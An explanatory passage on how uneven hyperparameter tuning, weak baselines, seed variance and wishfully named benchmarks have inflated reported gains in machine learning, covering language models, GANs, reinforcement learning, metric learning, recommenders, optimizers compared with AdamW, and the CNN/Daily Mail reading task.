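Training starts from random parameter values, so the same network with the same hyperparameters gets a slightly different score each time. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different starting values and found that perplexity on Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4 points. It varied almost as much when they repeated a run with the same starting values, because the computer does not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. The choice of test text added another 0.12 to 0.3 points of variation.

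They concluded that a difference of 1.0 between models trained in this way is reliable. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the RHN is well above this threshold, but the gap of 0.2 between the one-layer LSTM and the NAS cell is below it. Luck in tuning explains little of the result. A tuner that tries thousands of settings might pick a lucky run instead of a good setting, but the best validation scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the repeated runs.

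The second dataset, Wikitext-2, is about twice as large. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 65.9, the NAS cell 69.8 and the RHN 75.6. Earlier researchers had reused their Penn Treebank settings on this dataset. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 after they tuned it on Wikitext-2. The settings therefore made a difference of 10.4 points, more than the 9.7 points between the best and worst of the three designs.

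The finding is weaker on Enwik8, where the model predicts single characters. Researchers score this task in bits per character, the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, so 1.3 bits corresponds to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely characters. With 46 million parameters, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30 and the NAS cell scored 1.33. With 27 million, the LSTM and the RHN tied again at 1.31 and the NAS cell scored 1.40. Neither the LSTM nor the RHN matched the 1.27 that the RHN's inventors had published. Melis and colleagues attribute this gap to their shorter training, which went through the data 14 times, about a tenth as often as the inventors had. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

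Their paper's two summaries of the results do not fit together well. The abstract says that LSTMs outperform the newer models, which is wrong for Enwik8. The analysis says that the three designs are closely matched on all three datasets, although the RHN trails by nearly ten times their threshold on Wikitext-2. On all three datasets, neither newer design beat the LSTM once all of them had the same tuning. Stephen Merity and colleagues, working independently at the same time, reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on Wikitext-2 with their own version of an LSTM, so the LSTM's strong scores do not depend on one group's tuner.

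### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Researchers proposed many variants, often with a new loss function. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GANs and one generator of a different kind on four image datasets, using nearly the same network structure for all the GANs. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset, then repeated the training 50 times with the best setting. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

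Their score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Three of the methods show the pattern:

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN (non-saturating loss) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

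The ranking depends on the dataset. The version with a gradient penalty was the best method on faces and the worst GAN on digits. Lucic and colleagues also found that a weaker method with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. They concluded that most methods reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any of them consistently beats the original.

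Their numbers support the point about budgets better than the claim of equality. The Wasserstein GAN's average is lower than the original's on all four datasets, and on three of them the gap is much larger than the uncertainty in an average of 50 runs. A new random search might find better settings for either method, so the gaps are less certain than the repeated runs suggest. But on faces, the original's 55 and the Wasserstein GAN's 30 are hard to call similar scores. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks and more complex images might produce bigger differences.

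### Simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Results vary so much between runs that it can be hard to tell whether there was any gain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the algorithm Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used the same hyperparameters each time and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

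The two averages differed significantly by a standard test ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), although both groups used the same algorithm. If one group had been labeled as a new algorithm, a paper could have reported a significant gain. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will put most of the lucky runs in one group. The experiment therefore shows that a false gain can occur with five runs per group, but not how often this happens. Some published comparisons used fewer than five runs, or reported only the best of a larger number.

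Henderson and colleagues also ran three implementations of TRPO on the same task with the same network size. The original code earned an average reward of 1,939, while the other two earned 834 and 205. A newer algorithm, PPO, earned 2,201 with a network of that size. This is about ten times the reward of the weakest TRPO implementation, but its lead over the original code is within the margin of error. A researcher who tests a new algorithm against a downloaded baseline may therefore be measuring how well the baseline was programmed rather than whether the new algorithm is better.

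### Image search and a copied baseline

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that searching with a photo of a bird returns others of the same species. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 loss functions for this task, and also tested one of them with a rule for choosing which images to compare. They used the same pretrained network throughout, tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automatic search, and averaged the results of ten final runs. Their three datasets contain photos of birds, cars and online products.

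The oldest loss Musgrave and colleagues tried was the contrastive loss from 2006, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. On birds, it found a nearest image of the right class in 68.1% of searches, the highest score of any loss, though one newer method came within half a point. On cars it reached 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%. The newer losses' leads on cars and products are larger than the margins of error, and on cars the best newer loss makes about a fifth fewer mistakes. Musgrave and colleagues call the progress "marginal at best", which is a little harsh. But many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, and none of the newer losses came close to that in these tests.

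Some of the low scores for the old losses seem to come from a single 2016 paper. Its version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. For the triplet loss, another old method, it set the margin hyperparameter to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors copied the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

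New losses also benefited from changes that had nothing to do with the loss. A widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already finds the right species for 48.7% of birds and GoogleNet for 41.1%. The code for a 2019 paper freezes the network's batch normalization parameters during training, which the paper does not mention. According to a comment in the code, this adds 2 points on birds. Most authors also had no validation set and chose their settings by test scores.

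Musgrave and colleagues add that if a gain does not exist, any explanation of it must be wrong. A paper that doesn't identify the source of its gains can therefore end up presenting speculation as explanation. Their argument holds for the bird dataset, but the car and product datasets still show a smaller gain that needs explaining.

### Recommenders and search engines

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles based on what people have chosen before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) identified 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task, and could reproduce seven. They then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending what users with similar tastes liked, trying 35 settings for each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. On the Epinions dataset, researchers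 hid an item each user had chosen and tested whether a method would suggest it. One neural method included the hidden item in its top five suggestions for 42% of users, while showing everyone the five most popular items succeeded for 54%.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over a well-tuned linear model was at most about 5%, and on some measures it had no lead. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the study to 26 papers in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They could reproduce 12, and simpler methods outperformed 11 of those. Each neural method had to beat the best of several baselines, which is harder than beating one that its authors picked in advance, but is a reasonable requirement for papers that claim to improve on the state of the art.

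Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also describe how several later papers adopted a weak baseline, a 2017 method called neural collaborative filtering. Two simple methods beat it on one of the two datasets in its original paper, and a linear model beat it on the other. A new network could therefore beat this baseline without improving on a much older method.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, had already studied how weak baselines affected search engine research. They collected results on standard test collections from papers at two conferences from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of the experiments reported improvements, but Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, found no overall gain in absolute performance on the main collections during those years.

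Many papers can report gains over a baseline while the best score stays the same. Suppose the usual baseline scores 0.20 and the best existing system scores 0.25. If ten groups each improve on the baseline by 10%, they each reach 0.22, which is still below the best system. If each group had instead improved on the previous group's system by 10%, the score would have risen from 0.20 to 0.52. The ten techniques might still be useful in combination, but techniques that help separately do not always help together.

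The information retrieval researcher Jimmy Lin complained about weak baselines again in the neural network era, but he also recognised that transformers had brought real progress on some search tasks.

### Whether the re-evaluations are fair

Researchers who repeat a comparison also make choices that can favour the old method. Melis and colleagues concede that their setup may somehow have suited LSTMs. They gave the RHN 5 layers on Penn Treebank, while its inventors had used 10. Switching to a different form of dropout lowered the larger RHN's perplexity from 62.2 to 61.0 but raised the LSTM's from 58.3 to 62.9. If each design uses the form that suits it better, the LSTM's lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.7, still well above the threshold of 1.0.

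In the metric learning study, the batch size put one method at a clear disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method with batches of 32 images, and FastAP, a loss from 2019, came last on the bird dataset. When they repeated the test with batches of 256, FastAP did about as well as the other losses. They reported this themselves and left FastAP out when they calculated the average improvement over the old losses.

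The recommender studies are more open to this objection. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched for new hyperparameters for the baselines, but in all but one case of the larger study they kept the neural methods' published settings. They argue that these settings should still be the best ones because they used the same data and evaluation as the original papers. This is reasonable, since the methods' inventors had a strong incentive to find good settings, but it assumes that they succeeded. Melis and colleagues avoided this assumption by tuning everything again. In at least two of the original recommender papers, the inventors used test scores to decide which stage of training to report, an error that favoured their own method.

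Henderson and colleagues' experiment did not compare old and new methods, since both groups of runs used the same algorithm. The other studies agree across several fields, so a bias towards old methods is unlikely to explain all of their results. Their agreement does not show how common inflated gains are in machine learning as a whole, because researchers tend to re-examine results that already look doubtful.

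### Tuning as a contribution

A gain that comes from tuning is still a gain. Melis and colleagues' own paper set records on two datasets by tuning a design from 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt count extensive tuning among the ways the field really advances. They object when a paper credits a new architecture instead, because readers then learn the wrong lesson. They suggest that the community might have gained more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures.

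Melis and colleagues also measured how much those details mattered on Penn Treebank. Their best LSTM used the same word representations for input and output, and its perplexity worsened from 58.3 to 63.2 when they removed this feature. It worsened to 64.5 when they instead removed a form of dropout that keeps the same units switched off throughout a stretch of text. Either change made more difference than replacing the LSTM with one of the newer designs.

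Ease of tuning can also be a real advantage. Lucic and colleagues note that with a fixed number of trials, a method with few hyperparameters does better than one with many. They consider this fair, because anyone who uses the method will face the same search. Researchers could legitimately claim that a new design reaches a good score in 20 trials where the old one needs 2,000, but they would have to report how scores change with the number of trials, as Lucic and colleagues did for GANs. Tuning effort also matters in comparisons of optimizers, whose results depend heavily on the learning rate.

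### AlexNet and the cost of finding out

Careful comparisons can take a lot of computation. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. They compared this with a grid of five values for each of six hyperparameters, which would take $5^6 = 15{,}625$ trials (their paper mistakenly prints $6^5$, "nearly 8000"). They warn that equally careful work on machine translation would take far more computation because the datasets are much larger. They suggest that researchers could compete in "leagues", each with a fixed computing budget per model, so that small groups would not have to match the tuning of large ones.

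AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, is the best case for publishing a result before explaining it. The paper appeared without ablations, and testing every part first would have made the field wait for it, only to add information that others could easily supply later.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept this argument for AlexNet. They also take seriously the worry that strict standards could keep unusual ideas out of print, and they mention economics, where a single paper can take years to publish. They describe their standards as strong heuristics, and if an idea can't be shared without breaking them, they would rather see it published. But they reply, as they do to the analogy with stochastic gradient descent, that the extra work often takes only a few days. They add that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies, for example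 of activation functions or hyperparameter search. They see many of the field's looser habits as a result of its success, not a cause.

Melis and colleagues offer another reason not to generalise from AlexNet. They write that when neural language models began to replace older kinds, the improvements were so large that uneven tuning could not hide them. Researchers now mostly compare one neural network with another, and the differences are much smaller. The published gap between the RHN and the NAS cell was only 1.4 points, while re-tuning changed each model's result by more than 3. Readers can learn very little from a gain of that size until someone has tuned both models with equal care.

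Limited time or compute is also a poor excuse when the baseline needs little of either, as is the case for many of the simple recommenders. The excuse will become weaker if AI systems can run ablations with little human effort.

Some authors may also leave out an ablation because it could make their work look less impressive. Reviewers value technical novelty, so a paper with three new components may do better than one reporting that two of them were useless. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They would rate a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results above a paper that combines all three ideas for the same gain.

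### What an ablation can miss

Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". It can mislead when the effects of components overlap. Suppose a baseline scores 80%, a new method with two added components scores 84%, and either component alone is enough to produce the whole gain. Removing either one leaves the score at 84%, so a reader would conclude that neither component matters, although removing both would lower the score to 80%.

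An ablation also tests only the new method. Removing the RHN's components one at a time could have shown that each of them helped, but not that a better-tuned LSTM could beat the RHN. Showing that would have required putting the same effort into the LSTM. The re-evaluations of language models, GANs and metric learning reached their findings because they tuned the baselines as well.

Researchers can also learn why a method works without removing any of its parts, for example by studying its errors or checking whether a result holds on different data. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2016 study in which Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a sample of questions from a test meant to measure whether programs could understand news articles. In the sample, a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous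 or contained errors in the data. Simpler neural networks and a linear classifier then outscored the complicated architectures others had built for the task. An ablation of those architectures might have shown which parts raised the score, but not that the test required so little reading.

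## Optimizers reported to beat Adam

Uneven tuning can also inflate the gains reported for new optimizers. The usual baseline for language models is now AdamW, the variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, gives a simplified form of the update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

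The new hyperparameter $\lambda$ is called weight decay. With $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, each step removes 0.04% of every weight.

A claimed speedup compares how much training two optimizers need to reach the same loss. Researchers usually measure training in steps or tokens (words or pieces of words). If AdamW needs 12 billion tokens to reach a loss that a new optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.2 times. If each of the new optimizer's steps takes 10% longer, the speedup in training time is only about 1.09 times.

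### Rankings that depended on the search, 2019 to 2021

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that some optimizers can imitate others. Momentum is gradient descent that also repeats a fraction of the previous step. Adam can behave almost exactly like it if $\epsilon$ is very large. With $\epsilon = 1000$ and $\sqrt{v}$ between 0.1 and 10, Adam's denominator varies by only about 1%, so its effective learning rate is almost constant. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum.

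Two earlier comparisons had found cases where Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. Choi and colleagues first reproduced a 2017 result on small photographs, in which Adam and RMSProp had higher test error than simpler methods. The original study had searched only over learning rates. When Choi and colleagues also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum setting, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. They then reproduced the rankings on two tasks from a 2019 benchmark, where Adam was behind momentum on one and slightly behind plain gradient descent on the other. After they tuned every hyperparameter, Adam came first on both tasks, momentum second and gradient descent last.

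The best value of $\epsilon$ differed by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, yet most papers left it at $10^{-8}$. Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search range, chosen after preliminary runs. They admit that these choices drew on past experience, and there is no neutral way to make two ranges equal when the hyperparameters mean different things. Their argument that an optimizer should do at least as well as any simpler one it can imitate also assumes enough trials to find the right settings, so someone who can run only a few may still do better with a simpler optimizer.

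Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested 15 popular optimizers on eight tasks. They combined four learning-rate schedules with four tuning budgets (the default settings alone, or 25, 50 or 75 trials), which took 53,760 training runs. No optimizer was best across all the tasks, and newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the field was in danger of being "drowned by noise".

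They tuned Adam's learning rate and both of its averaging settings but not $\epsilon$, so by Choi and colleagues' argument their result may understate what Adam can do. They also left out transformers because of the cost. Their result therefore could not settle the claims that followed, most of which concerned language models.

### An invented example

These numbers are made up to show how unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. Two optimizers each train the same model at six learning rates, and the table gives the final loss:

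| Learning rate | Old optimizer | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.35 | 3.31 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 3.26 |
| 0.002 | 3.24 | **3.23** |
| 0.004 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| 0.008 | **3.20** | 3.32 |
| 0.016 | 3.28 | 3.45 |

The inventors try all six rates for the new optimizer and get a loss of 3.23. For the old one, they copy a rate of 0.001 from an earlier paper and get 3.29. If doubling the training data lowers the loss by 0.06 in this setting, they can report that the new optimizer is twice as fast. If they had run six trials for each, the old optimizer would have had the lower loss, 3.20, and the new one's speedup would have been about 0.7.

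The new optimizer does better than Adam at the three lowest learning rates and worse at the three highest. Using the same rate for both would therefore not have made the comparison fair, because the result would depend on which rate was chosen.

### Eleven optimizers on language models

By 2025, researchers had reported that a dozen or so new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers of large models still used AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, to check the reported speedups. They trained transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they used up to eight times the standard 20 tokens of data per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

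They tuned in three phases. First, for each optimizer in six small settings, they took one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no new value did. Second, they identified the hyperparameters whose best value changes with model size or the amount of data, and retuned only those in six further settings. Third, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, where a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute.

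To measure speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss for each model size as a function of the amount of data $D$:

$$L(D) = a\,D^{-b} + c$$

They then solved for the amount of data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. Their appendix gives the losses for AdamW and Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. With $D$ in multiples of the standard amount, AdamW's four losses fit $a = 0.24$, $b = 0.49$ and $c = 2.665$, which gives these approximate speedups:

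| Data | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.905 | 2.886 | 1.18 |
| 2× | 2.836 | 2.827 | 1.12 |
| 4× | 2.787 | 2.780 | 1.13 |
| 8× | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.10 |

The best speedup was about 1.4 times on the smallest models and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest optimizers on the small models all worked on whole matrices, as Muon does. At the largest size they were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. The lower loss also did not improve scores on ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the largest models averaged 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon.

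The figure of 1.1 is imprecise because it rests on a loss difference of 0.004, and Wen and colleagues treated improvements of up to 0.003 as too small to count when tuning. An error of 0.003 in either loss would change the speedup by about 0.08. They also compared optimizers by tokens, reasoning that a good implementation keeps the extra computation of matrix-based methods below 10% per step. An overhead near that limit would cancel a speedup of 1.1. Their abstract calls the speedup "inversely proportional to model scale", which is too strong, because a model ten times larger would then have a tenth of the speedup.

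Rankings can change easily even in a careful study. In the appendix, Wen and colleagues write that NAdamW outperformed Muon when they trained the smallest model on 16 times the standard data, with a loss of 3.200 against Muon's 3.202 at a learning rate of 0.008. But they also list a Muon run at a learning rate of 0.004 with a loss of 3.192, lower than NAdamW's.

### Where the twofold speedups came from

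One cause of the inflated claims was an under-tuned baseline. Several papers used the settings OpenAI published for GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by raising only that learning rate. A new optimizer could therefore show a twofold speedup over that baseline without being faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

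The other cause was how researchers compared the optimizers, especially when they compared them before training had ended. The learning rate usually rises at the start of training and then falls towards zero, and much of the improvement in loss comes during the fall. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during this fall. Changing only the weight decay could make the loss drop faster at first and level off sooner.

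*ARO* (2026), a paper on matrix-based optimizers, describes a related bias in counting the tokens needed to reach a target loss. For example, a new optimizer's run might be planned for 10 billion tokens and AdamW's for 20 billion. At 10 billion tokens, the new optimizer has finished lowering its learning rate, while AdamW is still training at a high one. AdamW may reach the same loss only near the end of its run, making the new optimizer look almost twice as fast. Wen and colleagues avoided this bias by fitting their curve to the final losses of completed AdamW runs. *ARO* also traces some unrealistically high speedups to experiments that stored the model's weights at low numerical precision.

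Wen and colleagues went through the earlier claims and suggested a reason for each discrepancy:

| Optimizer | Reported speedup | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | Poorly shuffled data favoured a low learning rate for AdamW |
| MARS | 2× | Similar AdamW baseline to Sophia's |
| Muon, as tested by the Kimi developers | 2× | Low learning rate for AdamW; some comparisons before the rate had fully decayed |
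| SWAN and DION | 2–3× | Less than the standard amount of data |
| SPlus | 2× | Constant learning rate |
| Soap | 1.4× | Close to the 1.2–1.3× they measured |

The claim for Soap held up best, and its inventors had run a separate search for the baseline. The first version of the MARS paper itself reported that a higher learning rate made AdamW much better. Sophia's case is more forgivable because its inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not shuffle the training data completely, and high learning rates work well only with complete shuffling. They found the best rate for their own setup, but the speedup did not carry over to one with better shuffling.

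Seven years after Lipton and Steinhardt's critique, researchers were still crediting new optimizers with gains that came largely from unequal tuning, even in a heavily studied area where a false claim can waste a lot of computing time. This doesn't show how common the fault is elsewhere, because optimizers are unusually easy to check. Anyone can swap one for another and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

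### Gains that survived

A re-evaluation can also under-tune the new methods. At 1.2 billion parameters and the standard amount of data, Wen and colleagues list 20 runs for AdamW, two for Muon and one for Soap. Soap's single run ended at a loss of 2.940, well behind AdamW's 2.905, although Soap was slightly ahead at every larger amount of data. The predicted settings may have suited Soap badly at the standard amount.

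*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports this suspicion. It derives rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model grows. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Both studies' figures are well below 2, but the studies used different training data and different ways of choosing settings, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate for a typical large model.

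Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 study then proposed their own improvement. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue that Muon's advantage shrinks because of weight decay. As with batch normalization, multiplying many of a transformer's weight matrices by a constant hardly affects the output, so the effect of each step depends on how far it turns the matrix. If a matrix has length 10 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), a sideways step of length 0.1 turns it by about 0.01 radians. At length 20, the same step turns it half as far. Weight decay controls this angle indirectly, by limiting how long the matrix grows.

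Their method, Hyperball, controls it directly. It takes the update $u_t$ from an optimizer such as Adam or Muon, fixes the length of the step, and then rescales the matrix to its original length $R$:

$$W_{t+1} = R\,N\big(W_t - \alpha R\,N(u_t)\big), \qquad N(X) = \frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}$$

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, measured in training tokens, while Muon with weight decay was about 10% faster. The gap grew with longer training and appeared in the 2025 setup and a newer one. The paper's introduction describes the 20 to 30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the paper measures each method's speedup against AdamW. The gain over Muon with weight decay is about 9 to 18% (1.2 and 1.3 divided by 1.1).

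The other evidence in the paper is mixed. In a public contest with a fixed model and dataset, Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875 steps than AdamW did in 5,625. Adding Hyperball to Muon barely changed the loss after 3,325 steps, which was 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 without it. These runs were short, so they may understate a gain that grows with training. On a model of 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, a large difference for these comparisons. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this result is open to the objection that three of them raised in 2025.

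*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested Muon more fairly. It searched five learning rates and five weight decays for ordinary Muon, and only learning rates for Muon with Hyperball, which has no weight decay. The best losses were nearly equal, at 2.479 for ordinary Muon and 2.475 with Hyperball. With the largest weight decay in the search, ordinary Muon's loss was 2.500, so a comparison at that value would have made Hyperball's advantage look six times as large. These results support the claim that Hyperball is easier to tune more than the claim that it is faster. Easier tuning still helps anyone who can run only a few trials, and *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a low-budget language model trained with Muon and Hyperball.

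### One setting for nine tasks

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures ease of tuning and speed together. Its organizers include George Dahl, one of Choi's co-authors, and Frank Schneider, who worked on the 2019 benchmark whose rankings Choi and colleagues reversed. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 entries on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and reconstruction of medical scans. Each entry had to use the same hyperparameters, except batch size, on all nine tasks. An entry's score depends on how much wall-clock time it took to reach a target on each task, using identical hardware.

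Schedule-Free AdamW came first, as it had in the previous round. It uses an average of past weights instead of a schedule that lowers the learning rate. The result is good evidence of a real gain, though even Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target on only six of the nine tasks.

The second-place entry was named after AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks run for roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slower average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW, though a reader who saw only the ranking would have credited the slower average for second place. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the slower average came twelfth, although it was fast on language modelling.

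Two entries used Muon and scored 0.28 and 0.42. When Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time, better hyperparameters accounted for 0.11 of the 0.14 difference. Sharing Muon's extra computation among the processors, instead of repeating it on each, added 0.02 with the old hyperparameters and 0.04 with the new ones, so its measured benefit depended on the order of the changes.

They also ran 100 random settings on every task for four optimizers and measured how the best result improved with more trials. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo, which runs AdamW in an inner loop and periodically applies a second optimizer to the result, did best. With more trials, Muon and NAdamW overtook it. The order of those two depended on whether the setting could vary by task. With one setting for all nine tasks, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93, but with the best setting for each task, Muon scored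 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. Some of these scores use projected finishing times for runs that had not reached the target. Still, they show that giving each optimizer the same number of trials does not produce one correct ranking, so anyone claiming that one optimizer is faster than another needs to state how much tuning each received.

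## Overloaded and suggestive terms

The AdEMAMix entry in AlgoPerf was named after a component that hardly affected it. Names had misled AI researchers long before that, and McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, proposed a way to test them. Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to the three mistakes he ridiculed. Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar admission four decades after McDermott.

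### Renaming the parts of a program

McDermott's first target was the "wishful mnemonic", a name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that describes what a programmer hopes part of a program will do. Such a name affects how people see the program but not how it runs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he needs to show, and may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

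McDermott's other example was a semantic network, which stores knowledge as links between named items. A programmer might enter IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) and feel that the program now knows something about happiness. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky renames everything, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell from this that it was about happiness.

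Almost any program, even one that works, looks meaningless when its names are replaced with neutral symbols. But a sorting routine renamed G0034 still turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, so its author can defend it by running it. The happiness network, by contrast, can only return the link that someone typed in. The renaming test therefore helps find claims that rest on the name alone.

### How a test got the name "reading comprehension"

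Mitchell points out that researchers also give benchmarks wishful names, after the skills they hope to measure. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is a 2015 paper by Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. It introduced over a million questions made from news stories on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. The sites summarised each story in a few bullet points. Hermann and colleagues made each question by removing one name from a bullet point, and a program had to fill the gap. They also replaced every name with a numbered marker, so that a program could not answer from general knowledge about the people involved.

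*A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reproduces one of these questions: "producer _____ will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says." The story reports that a producer allegedly struck by ent212 will not press charges, and in the next sentence calls him "producer ent193". A human reader works out that both sentences are about the same man, but a program could find the answer just by looking for a marker right after the word "producer".

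To find out how much reading the questions required, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions by hand. They also counted how many of each type their own two programs answered correctly:

| What the question requires | Questions | Classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
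| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcoming an error in the markers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Resolving an ambiguity, or otherwise very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The first three rows add up to the 73% that Lipton and Steinhardt quote for questions answerable from a single sentence. A stricter count would include only the 54 questions in the first two rows, because Chen and colleagues do not define a partial clue by the number of sentences. Two questions clearly required several sentences, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 7%. Even 7% would be low for a test of comprehension.

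The classifier scores each marker using eight kinds of clue. The most useful clue compares the one or two words on either side of the gap with those on either side of the marker. Without it, accuracy on a set of CNN questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5%. Removing any other clue changed accuracy by no more than 3.4 points. On the CNN test set, the classifier scored 67.9%, while the best network in Hermann and colleagues' paper scored 63.8%. On the Daily Mail, the classifier scored 68.3% and their best network scored 69.0%. Chen and colleagues' neural network, a simplified version of one of Hermann's, beat both, with 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

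The name "reading comprehension" obscured how little of a story a program had to use. If the benchmark had been called "filling in names in news summaries", readers would have had more reason to ask how a program found the names. Chen and colleagues judged 25 of the 100 questions to be faulty, ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer confidently, and their network got 70 of the other 75 right. They concluded that better methods of understanding language had little left to gain on this dataset. The name also made the remaining errors look like failures to understand, because a score of 74% on a reading test suggests that the reader missed a quarter of the meaning.

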